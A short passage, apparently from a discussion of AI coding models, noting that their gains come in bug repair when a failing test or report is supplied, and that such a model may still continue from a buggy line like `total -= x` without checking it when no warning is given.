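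These gains are in repair, where the model is given a failing test or a report of the problem. A model that has become much better at fixing reported bugs could still continue from `total -= x` without checking it if it gets no such warning.
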